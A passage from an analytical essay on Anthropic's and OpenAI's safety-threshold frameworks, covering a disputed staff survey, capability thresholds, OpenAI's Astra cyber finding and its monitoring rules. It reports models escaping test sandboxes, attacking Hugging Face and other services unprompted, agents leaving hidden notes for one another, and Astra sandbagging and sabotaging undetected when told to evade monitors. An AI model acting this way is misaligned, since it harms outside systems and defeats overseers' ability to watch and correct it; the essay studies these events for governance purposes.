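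Anthropic then contacted only the five who had given the more worrying answers. It concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card's summary of results gives the final count as 0 of 16, although a later passage reports the first answers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate count would have shown that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no answer. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. It also criticised the survey's wording, because the title referred to ASL-4 and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

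A more basic problem was that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A unanimous "unlikely" could have come from 16 people who each put the chance at 4% or from 16 who each put it at 40%. In the worked example from the chapter on misses and false alarms, any probability above 5% justified a pause. The sample was also small. If the 16 had been randomly selected from staff, five positive answers would be consistent with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff holding that view. Even if the true count was zero, up to about 17% of all staff could have held it.

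The first answers would have satisfied the November rule, because fewer than half of the 16 people (five) gave answers that pointed to danger and the median productivity boost was again 100%. If Anthropic had kept that rule, it could have reported those answers without a follow-up. By questioning only those five people further, it gave outsiders a reason to distrust a finding that was probably correct.

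METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model but said its process "is breaking down".

Anthropic called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross it. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The report for Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic could take this precaution without settling the question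 because it only had to write a document, but it could not have treated a halt the same way.

### Nine-fold and 81-fold

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after that prediction. It replaced the entry-level researcher benchmark with a much higher threshold. Anthropic has since revised the wording, and the details here come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

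The threshold can now be crossed in two ways. The first is for Anthropic to determine that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, AI that did all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify, but AI that replaced only 95% of them would not.

The second way to reach the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This test covers a gap that METR found in the company's February risk report. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

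To explain "twice the rate", Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together they have the effect of a 9-fold increase in compute. Twice the rate means two normal years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, and not 18-fold. In general,

pace = log(the year's effective increase) ÷ log(9)

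so a normal year has a pace of 1 and the threshold is at 2. The other rows of this table apply the same formula to different years.

| Year | Compute | Algorithms | Effective increase | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| Compute grows three times as fast | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |
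| Compute stops growing, algorithms improve twice as fast | 1× | 9× | 9× | 1 |

If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, AI has to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Researchers' productivity may have to more than triple, since Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. If the speed of algorithmic progress rose only with the square root of research effort, for example, tripling it would take nine times the effort.

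In the fourth row, the pace reaches 2, but this does not count as a crossing if the increase came only from buying more chips. The last row illustrates a clarification Anthropic made in July. Without AI, progress in that year would have been 3-fold, a pace of 0.5, so AI has doubled the pace to 1. But Anthropic requires twice the pace of its fastest sustained period before AI contributed significantly, as well as twice the pace it would have expected without AI. Progress that holds steady because AI offsets a slowdown elsewhere therefore does not qualify.

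The example makes the threshold look more exact than it is. To apply it, Anthropic has to decide:

- how to measure "aggregate capabilities", since effective compute is only an illustration;
- how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe;
- which earlier period, covering at least three generations of models, was the fastest;
- how sure it must be when it expects a doubling but has not yet observed one;
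- how much of the increase is due to automation, and how much to extra staff and computing power.

Anthropic has had to clarify the wording twice. Version 3.0 described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic explained that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a meaning it had not intended. By July it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

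These choices now matter because METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for its October estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. If progress in a normal year is 9-fold, the estimate's interval of 1.3 to 3 times the normal pace would mean 17-fold to 729-fold progress in a year.

If METR's comparison period is the right baseline, METR's central estimate is exactly at the threshold. If AI was already speeding up research during 2025, the true baseline is slower and Anthropic may be past the threshold. If progress was faster in some earlier period, Anthropic may still be below the threshold. The policy lets Anthropic choose the baseline.

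Anthropic had last reported in August on whether the pace of its research had doubled. According to SiliconANGLE, it found that the pace had not doubled but was less confident of this than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company considered its research significantly faster, and that its clearest tests no longer registered gains.

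The evidence on replacing researchers is just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives results from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The policy does not specify what score on this or any other test would count as full replacement.

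### What a crossing would require now

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models beyond the AI research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even state-backed users and thieves could not use them to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security that can stop malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. Its own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all important development work, and tests of its models' behaviour. It started on some of these without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

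Crossing the threshold would require outside review if Anthropic removed so much from the public version of its risk report that readers could not judge the conclusions. It would also trigger the company's promises about competitors, which are its only remaining commitments to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
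| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one is careless or the evidence is unclear | No delay |

The third row describes the situation Anthropic says it fears. The policy does not state this case, but it follows from the other two rows. Version 2.2 treated uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason for restraint, whereas uncertainty about competitors now releases the company from its promise. If Anthropic were 70% sure that nobody would soon catch up, it would have to decide whether that amounted to clear evidence. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

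Anthropic publishes the findings in risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must state how much risk remains after safeguards, whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, and why the benefits justify the risk. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so some people outside the leadership can see when the public version is misleading.

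The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Under version 2.2, they had to inform both bodies before acting on a decision to deploy.

The board and the trust must approve a report only when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This applies when Anthropic finds that the industry's models pose a high risk and argues that its own add little to it. If the two officers find that the overall risk is low, they make the decision. The temptation to shade a finding may therefore move from whether a model has crossed the threshold to whether the overall risk is high. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask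 for an outside review, but it did not ask for one for the August report.

### Candour against preparation

Karnofsky described pressure under the old policy to find that models lack dangerous abilities, and the earlier worked example shows how strong that pressure can be. Suppose a company loses 10 units from a long halt, while releasing a model that has crossed the threshold without safeguards causes a loss of 20, of which the company bears a third, or about 6.7. The company then loses more from the halt than from the release, even if it is certain that the model has crossed. The people who run its detector know that a positive finding will hurt their employer whether or not it is true.

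The AI R&D-4 determination depended on whom Anthropic surveyed, how it worded the question and whose answers it checked. The new threshold depends on the choice of baseline. In each case, someone who sincerely wants the right answer can still make whichever choice is convenient, so convenience can affect the result without anyone lying.

If the company's only response to crossing the threshold is to publish a report, which costs 0.1 units, it has little reason to avoid declaring a crossing, but also less reason to prepare for one. Suppose it could build safeguards in advance for 3 units that would prevent 80% of the harm, and it thinks its next model has a 50% chance of crossing.

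If the company must halt when it crosses the threshold without safeguards, building them saves it an expected 5 units, so it builds them. If it only has to issue a report, its only remaining reason to build them is to reduce its own share of the harm. The safeguards would reduce that share by 0.5 × 0.8 × 6.7, or about 2.7 units, which is less than they cost. For society as a whole, they would prevent an expected loss of 8 units.

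The threat of a halt produces this benefit only if the company expects to admit that its model has crossed the threshold. If it can always conclude that the model is below the threshold, it avoids both the halt and the cost of the safeguards. A costly automatic response therefore works best when the company can't influence the detector. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to let a company judge its own model against a vague threshold when a crossing could stop its business, but it is a weaker reason to keep the threshold vague and remove the consequences.

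Anthropic's experience supports both halves of the argument. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop the biology classifiers, but that was a requirement it could meet. For the higher levels, it considered defining the safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's intent.

To replace the pressure that its pause commitment created, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grades itself on them. By April it had met two goals by launching its security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is a modest achievement. The company may also lower its goals, though it says it will try not to do so merely because it has missed them.

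Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has become more candid. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reports that the August risk report raised the estimated risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, often a severe critic, wrote that the company had revealed a lot that it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming". But while the old policy was in force, Anthropic had already admitted how uncertain it was about Opus 4.6, so the change of policy cannot be the only cause.

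If the public reacts more mildly to an admission of high risk, as GovAI's Williams and Freund expect, the company will find the admission easier to make but will also have less reason to change course.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics accuse Anthropic of abandoning a commitment when it became inconvenient. Version 2.2 described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 made the strongest safeguards a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It had hoped that governments would act by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, but they had not.

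Anthropic did not breach its policy, which allowed amendments, and it announced and explained this one before declaring that it had crossed any threshold that required a halt. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors carry on, because that is when a company most wants to continue. Anthropic withdrew the promise for that case and kept it for cases in which pausing is easier. People have a fair complaint if they had relied on Anthropic to pause even when its competitors continued.

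Anthropic's changes to its thresholds make the complaint stronger. In October 2024 it turned a threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but would lead to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the threshold based on an entry-level researcher, soon after predicting that models would match one. In May it rewrote a threshold for novel biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new wording covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report conceded that Anthropic's models may give threat actors significant help, but found that they did not meet the new threshold.

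Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and in March 2025 it had added a threshold. Some of the revisions may well describe the danger better. But when the company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just convenient. Mowshowitz now expects developers to modify any threshold that a model crosses if the crossing seems harmless, and to act on obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz would prefer them to honour even thresholds that seem mistaken, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons why a crossing should not count.

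Anthropic has also used its discretion to withhold a model. It does not plan to release Model 2, although it had not declared the AI research threshold crossed. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model may be too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to competitors. Axios notes that the company is not slowing development broadly.

### One judgement instead of two steps

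In November 2025 Anthropic's process was close to a two-step trigger, in which test scores raise an alarm and people may cancel it. Opus 4.5 exceeded some of the scores the company had fixed in advance, and people then examined the model more closely and decided that it had not crossed the threshold. In February 2026 the scores no longer helped with that decision, and the survey had no fixed rule for interpreting the answers. Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now decide what the evidence shows and what to do about it. The officer also interprets the policy, and the two propose changes to it, subject to the board's approval.

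The case is therefore poor evidence against two-step triggers, because Anthropic gave up both the fixed test for whether a model had reached the threshold and the fixed response. It could have kept a fixed test by announcing that AI R&D-4 would count as reached if at least a quarter of a random sample of staff said, in their first answers, that a model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The February figure of 31% would have met that test. If the required response had been a sabotage report and a public decision on whether to do more, Anthropic would have had to do little beyond what it did anyway. Everyone would then have known that the company replaced the threshold after a model had reached it.

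Every new model would soon set off such an alarm, as happened with the benchmark scores, and staff who knew the rule might let its consequences influence their answers. Anthropic would have needed a series of alarms at higher levels of ability, each with its own rule and based on an anonymous survey or some other measure. Version 3.4 acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding responses, may be sensible, but it sets none for AI research.

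## OpenAI's Astra and the critical cybersecurity threshold

Anthropic replaced its AI research threshold without ever declaring that a model had reached it. OpenAI, however, announced on September 1, 2026 that a model called Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It released the model to the public two days later. OpenAI had also stopped part of its training that summer after a break-in by its own models, but no capability test had triggered the stop.

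### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each dangerous capability the company tracks. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases such a model. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release.

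A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only the goal. OpenAI is to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document contained no such standard. OpenAI had no Critical models then, and expected to update the framework before it had one.

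Automated tests come first. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a given capability level. Experts may then investigate further. The finding on whether the model has reached that level also reflects "holistic judgment", so a test score alone does not decide it.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. This separates assessment from decision, but the company's leadership, which would have to order a halt, also appoints the group's members and chair. Leadership may also decide without the group, which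 cannot "filibuster".

### The first High model and a disputed safeguard

In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, which writes software, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI extended its safeguards to a general-purpose model in March, according to *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a summary of a later safety report.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, before the company uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally. Models rated High in biology or AI self-improvement do not carry this requirement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex without these safeguards, violating its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law. OpenAI denied any violation. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require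 the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3 Codex had that ability.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the wording of the requirement, which has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits one plausible account of the requirement's purpose, because the description of the risk beside it does mention autonomy. A model with both cyber and autonomous abilities could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and the company could then become unable to track every other risk. A separate table, on long-range autonomy, lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model that is High or Critical in any category.

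Both sides accepted that OpenAI was treating the model as High but disagreed about what that required, so a better detector would not have prevented the dispute. Even if the safeguards were due, it would have been hard to tell whether OpenAI had complied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

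OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties. It presents the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. That could make it harder for a regulator to treat a broken promise in the Preparedness Framework as a breach of the law.

### From the break-in to the release

Five months after the dispute, OpenAI's models did escape their sandboxes, during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced safeguards so that testers could see the models' full capabilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two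 weeks*, adds that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named. For months beforehand, the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

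OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. But on August 6, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

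On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it declared the Critical threshold met in *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement.

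| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | The break-in | Case by case over the following weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | The break-in | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability | As each workload met the rules |
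| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security standards, which drew on both events | August 28 |

OpenAI's explanations do not consistently separate these causes. On August 18 it gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it linked the two-week pause to the break-in alone. The order of events supports the September account. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI imposed strict controls on training after the break-in and determined only "soon after" that Astra might be Critical.

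### Why an incident stopped training when no test had

None of the models involved in the break-in was designated Critical. OpenAI had assessed all its earlier models, including its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at most. Under the framework, High capability does not require a halt to training. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, the framework commits it only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI therefore used its discretion to pause when the detector had not triggered and the framework did not require a pause. This was the helpful kind of discretion in the earlier worked example.

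Before the pause, OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do and so was not monitoring it, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The framework's testing schedule is open to the same error. It requires tests before a release, but requires them during development only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk by then. If the forecast is too low, the tests may not run until it is too late.

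The break-in also happened during a test of dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, testers elicit a model's full capabilities by switching off the protections that would make it refuse, and a capable model can do the most harm in those conditions. A company therefore needs containment fit for a Critical model before it tests whether a model is Critical. OpenAI has since switched to a version of ExploitGym, the evaluation involved in the break-in, that stays offline throughout each run.

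An incident has a great advantage over a test score as evidence, because nobody at OpenAI could dismiss the break-in as an artefact of a benchmark. The break-in also showed what the models did with their abilities, which a capability threshold does not take into account. A model well below the threshold can still attack somebody's systems. But an incident reveals the danger only after harm has begun, and only if someone notices. The messages went undetected for months, which suggests that a company can miss a lot.

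These are good reasons to write incidents into the rule alongside test scores. A framework could require the developer to stop all runs of the same kind after unauthorised access to an outside system, until a review is complete. This rule would be easier to apply than most capability thresholds, because an intrusion either happened or did not, and false alarms would be rare. With such a rule, OpenAI would have known before July which runs it had to stop, and outsiders could have checked whether it stopped them. The rule would catch few dangerous models early, so it could not replace testing.

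### Whether OpenAI halted development

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the finding about Astra, OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework's instruction for a Critical model is to halt further development until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI instead continued to train and evaluate Astra wherever the work met its new controls.

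OpenAI can defend this in two ways. First, on August 7 it had found only that it could not rule out Critical capability. For models that OpenAI forecasts will be Critical, another passage of the framework calls for extra safeguards and does not mention a halt. Second, OpenAI could treat the controls it announced that day as the missing standard, which would mean the condition for ending a halt was already partly met.

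Neither defence leaves much of the original commitment. By the time OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, it had restarted the large run and was about to release the model, so the declaration stopped nothing. If a company can write the standard after the alarm, "halt until there is a standard" may mean a halt of only a day. OpenAI did make real sacrifices, and a partial pause may well have been the right response. But although people are supposed to choose the response in a two-step trigger, this framework had already narrowed the choice to a halt, and OpenAI had not used the preceding 16 months to define what would end one.

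### How OpenAI found that Astra was Critical

The most striking result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the source code and the patch that fixed it. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. A model that achieves the last of these gets full credit for the flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 signs it has shown.

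Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. This shows that it can exploit all 41 flaws, but not how reliably, because the model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success. A model that succeeded on 60% of independent attempts would exploit a given flaw at least once in five tries 99% of the time, and would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score.

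OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw from the following year and used that to take control. This takes skill, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

The company therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved full control on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test. Twenty flaws are enough to show a large difference between two models, but too few to measure a success rate precisely. The test will also become outdated, because the next model's training data may include the same 20 flaws. To use the test as a fixed detector,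 OpenAI would have to set a passing score and replace the list with a procedure for choosing flaws, such as taking the 20 latest severe ones disclosed after a model's training data ends. The difficulty would then vary from one set to the next.

Even a perfect result on a clean version would not establish that a model was Critical. Both tests start from known flaws and target one component outside the full browser, whereas the threshold concerns unknown flaws in real, well-defended systems. OpenAI's experts tested this more directly by giving Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, then supervising it without contributing ideas.

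Astra took 29 hours to find and combine unknown flaws in a widely used browser and break out of its sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control in less than 12 hours.

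Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found a more limited ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven challenges are too few to be reassuring, since a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all of them about 6% of the time.

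These results do not fit the definition neatly. OpenAI's experts had results for one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". A strict reader could have concluded that Astra was close to Critical but had not reached it. OpenAI declared a crossing despite this doubt. By September 1 that decision had become easy, because the safeguards were ready and the declaration would not delay the release.

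Programs scored most of the tests, but people decided which tests counted and whether the results added up to Critical, the finding with the most serious consequences under the framework. The same system card compares scores with numerical indicative thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement, but it gives none for the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had also retired the automated tests it used for High, because its models had saturated them.

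Cybersecurity suits a fixed rule better than biology does, because testers can see within hours whether an attack has worked and don't need a trial with human novices. OpenAI could have announced in advance that it would classify a model as Critical if the model broke into the current release of a major browser within 48 hours and without expert help. Astra took 41 hours in all, so it would have met that threshold. The rule would need regular revision, because browser makers fix the flaws that models find and the same test becomes harder each year. But it would give outsiders a definite event to look for and leave OpenAI free to decide how to respond.

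### Half an hour to clear an alert

OpenAI's new monitoring system comes closer to the two-step design than the company's capability threshold does. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the rule OpenAI published in August, the teams are expected to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false.

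Staff can cancel the alarm, as in one version of the two-step trigger, but if they are unsure or take too long, the activity is paused. Suppose ten of every 100 alerts are real, and in half an hour staff can correctly settle half of the real alerts and half of the false ones. If they pause whenever they are unsure, they stop 55 activities: the five confirmed violations, the five they could not confirm, and 45 harmless activities. If they had to be sure before pausing, they would stop only the five confirmed violations, and the other five would continue.

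Defaulting to a pause causes 50 more interruptions and prevents five violations, so it is worthwhile if an unchecked violation is more than ten times as harmful as an interruption. A violation by a model that can break into other companies' systems very probably is that harmful, because interrupting one run for a few hours does little harm. Monitoring is a larger burden than the interruptions, and OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models.

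OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so a model could have about an hour before anyone stops it. The research team helps judge the alert, although a pause would interrupt its work. The rule's wording, "expected to pause", is also weaker than a requirement. OpenAI could address some of these concerns by publishing how many alerts its staff cleared and how many of those later turned out to be real.

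Such a default cannot help when the monitor misses something. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

The framework has no equivalent default for a whole model. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for more evidence about a threshold, but it has no deadline, and nothing stops automatically while it waits. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule with a longer deadline. After an alarm, training would pause unless the group showed within, say, four weeks that the model was below the threshold. METR's template for smaller developers already sets a similar four-week deadline for confirming security. But pausing a frontier model's training costs far more than stopping one run, so a larger share of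 alarms would have to be correct to justify the default.

### For and against the September release

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework dropped an earlier ban on releasing any model above "medium" risk. Before 2025, that ban would have made a model like Astra harder to release. OpenAI did not invoke the framework's exit clause about competitors' models when it released Astra. It argued that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

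Those safeguards include keeping the most dangerous functions from the public. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, users could have the model review code for security problems but not write exploits. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin defended the limits, saying the same abilities could "make attackers more effective".

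The restrictions also keep legitimate defenders from finding flaws that attackers may find with other tools. OpenAI expected its checks to interrupt some harmless work too, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's test results support the release. Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

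Both results are less reassuring than they look. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, so OpenAI depends heavily on its other filters and on banning abusive users. Six days after the release, the company revised its system card to stress that observing no failures in the traps does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because the model may recognise tests.

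Astra's reduced monitorability is the best reason to have delayed the launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists it among the most important facts about the launch, but notes that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. It is still concerning because the company describes monitoring as a second layer of protection in case alignment fails, and that layer had become weaker in the first model it considered Critical. A delay would have given OpenAI time to develop other methods, although nobody knows how long that would take.

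Outsiders also had little information. When OpenAI announced its new controls in August, Forlini thought it was difficult to say whether they were adequate, because the company had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that paying close attention to agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Accounts also differed on who was running the detector. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

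Competitors did not follow OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios also observed that both companies were slowing some work and that "neither is stopping". At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons grow by about 19% in the 27 days between OpenAI's first announcement and the release, so OpenAI probably lost little ground by delaying. As with the biology thresholds, it could respond without giving up much. The episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safeguards for a Critical model took a year to build.

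### The framework OpenAI has yet to rewrite

In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. On September 28 it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes the company's safeguards from research to release. The main change is that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, after learning that isolated computing environments alone could not contain the models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). By early December the company had not published a successor to the 2025 framework.

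OpenAI has therefore developed and released a Critical model under a document that it had expected to update first. Astra's safeguards are public in outline, but there is still no general standard for later Critical models. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that the company has already gone further in cybersecurity with a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. If another model triggers the Critical threshold, outsiders will again be unable to tell in advance what conditions would have to be met for development to continue.

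OpenAI's September guidelines point to a different kind of trigger. They say that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then have to wait for a written argument that it was safe, instead of continuing until a test or a break-in interrupted it. The capability detector would help determine how strong that argument had to be, but the argument would be required even if the detector missed a capability. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. It has not yet committed to withholding a run that lacks one.

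## Clinical trial boards and bank capital rules: two older versions of the design

Anthropic and OpenAI both decided important parts of their triggers after the evidence had come in. Medical researchers and American bank regulators have for decades used numerical thresholds that they set in advance. When a clinical trial crosses a threshold, a committee considers the result and recommends a response, whereas the law prescribes much of the response when a bank crosses one.

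### Who watches a trial

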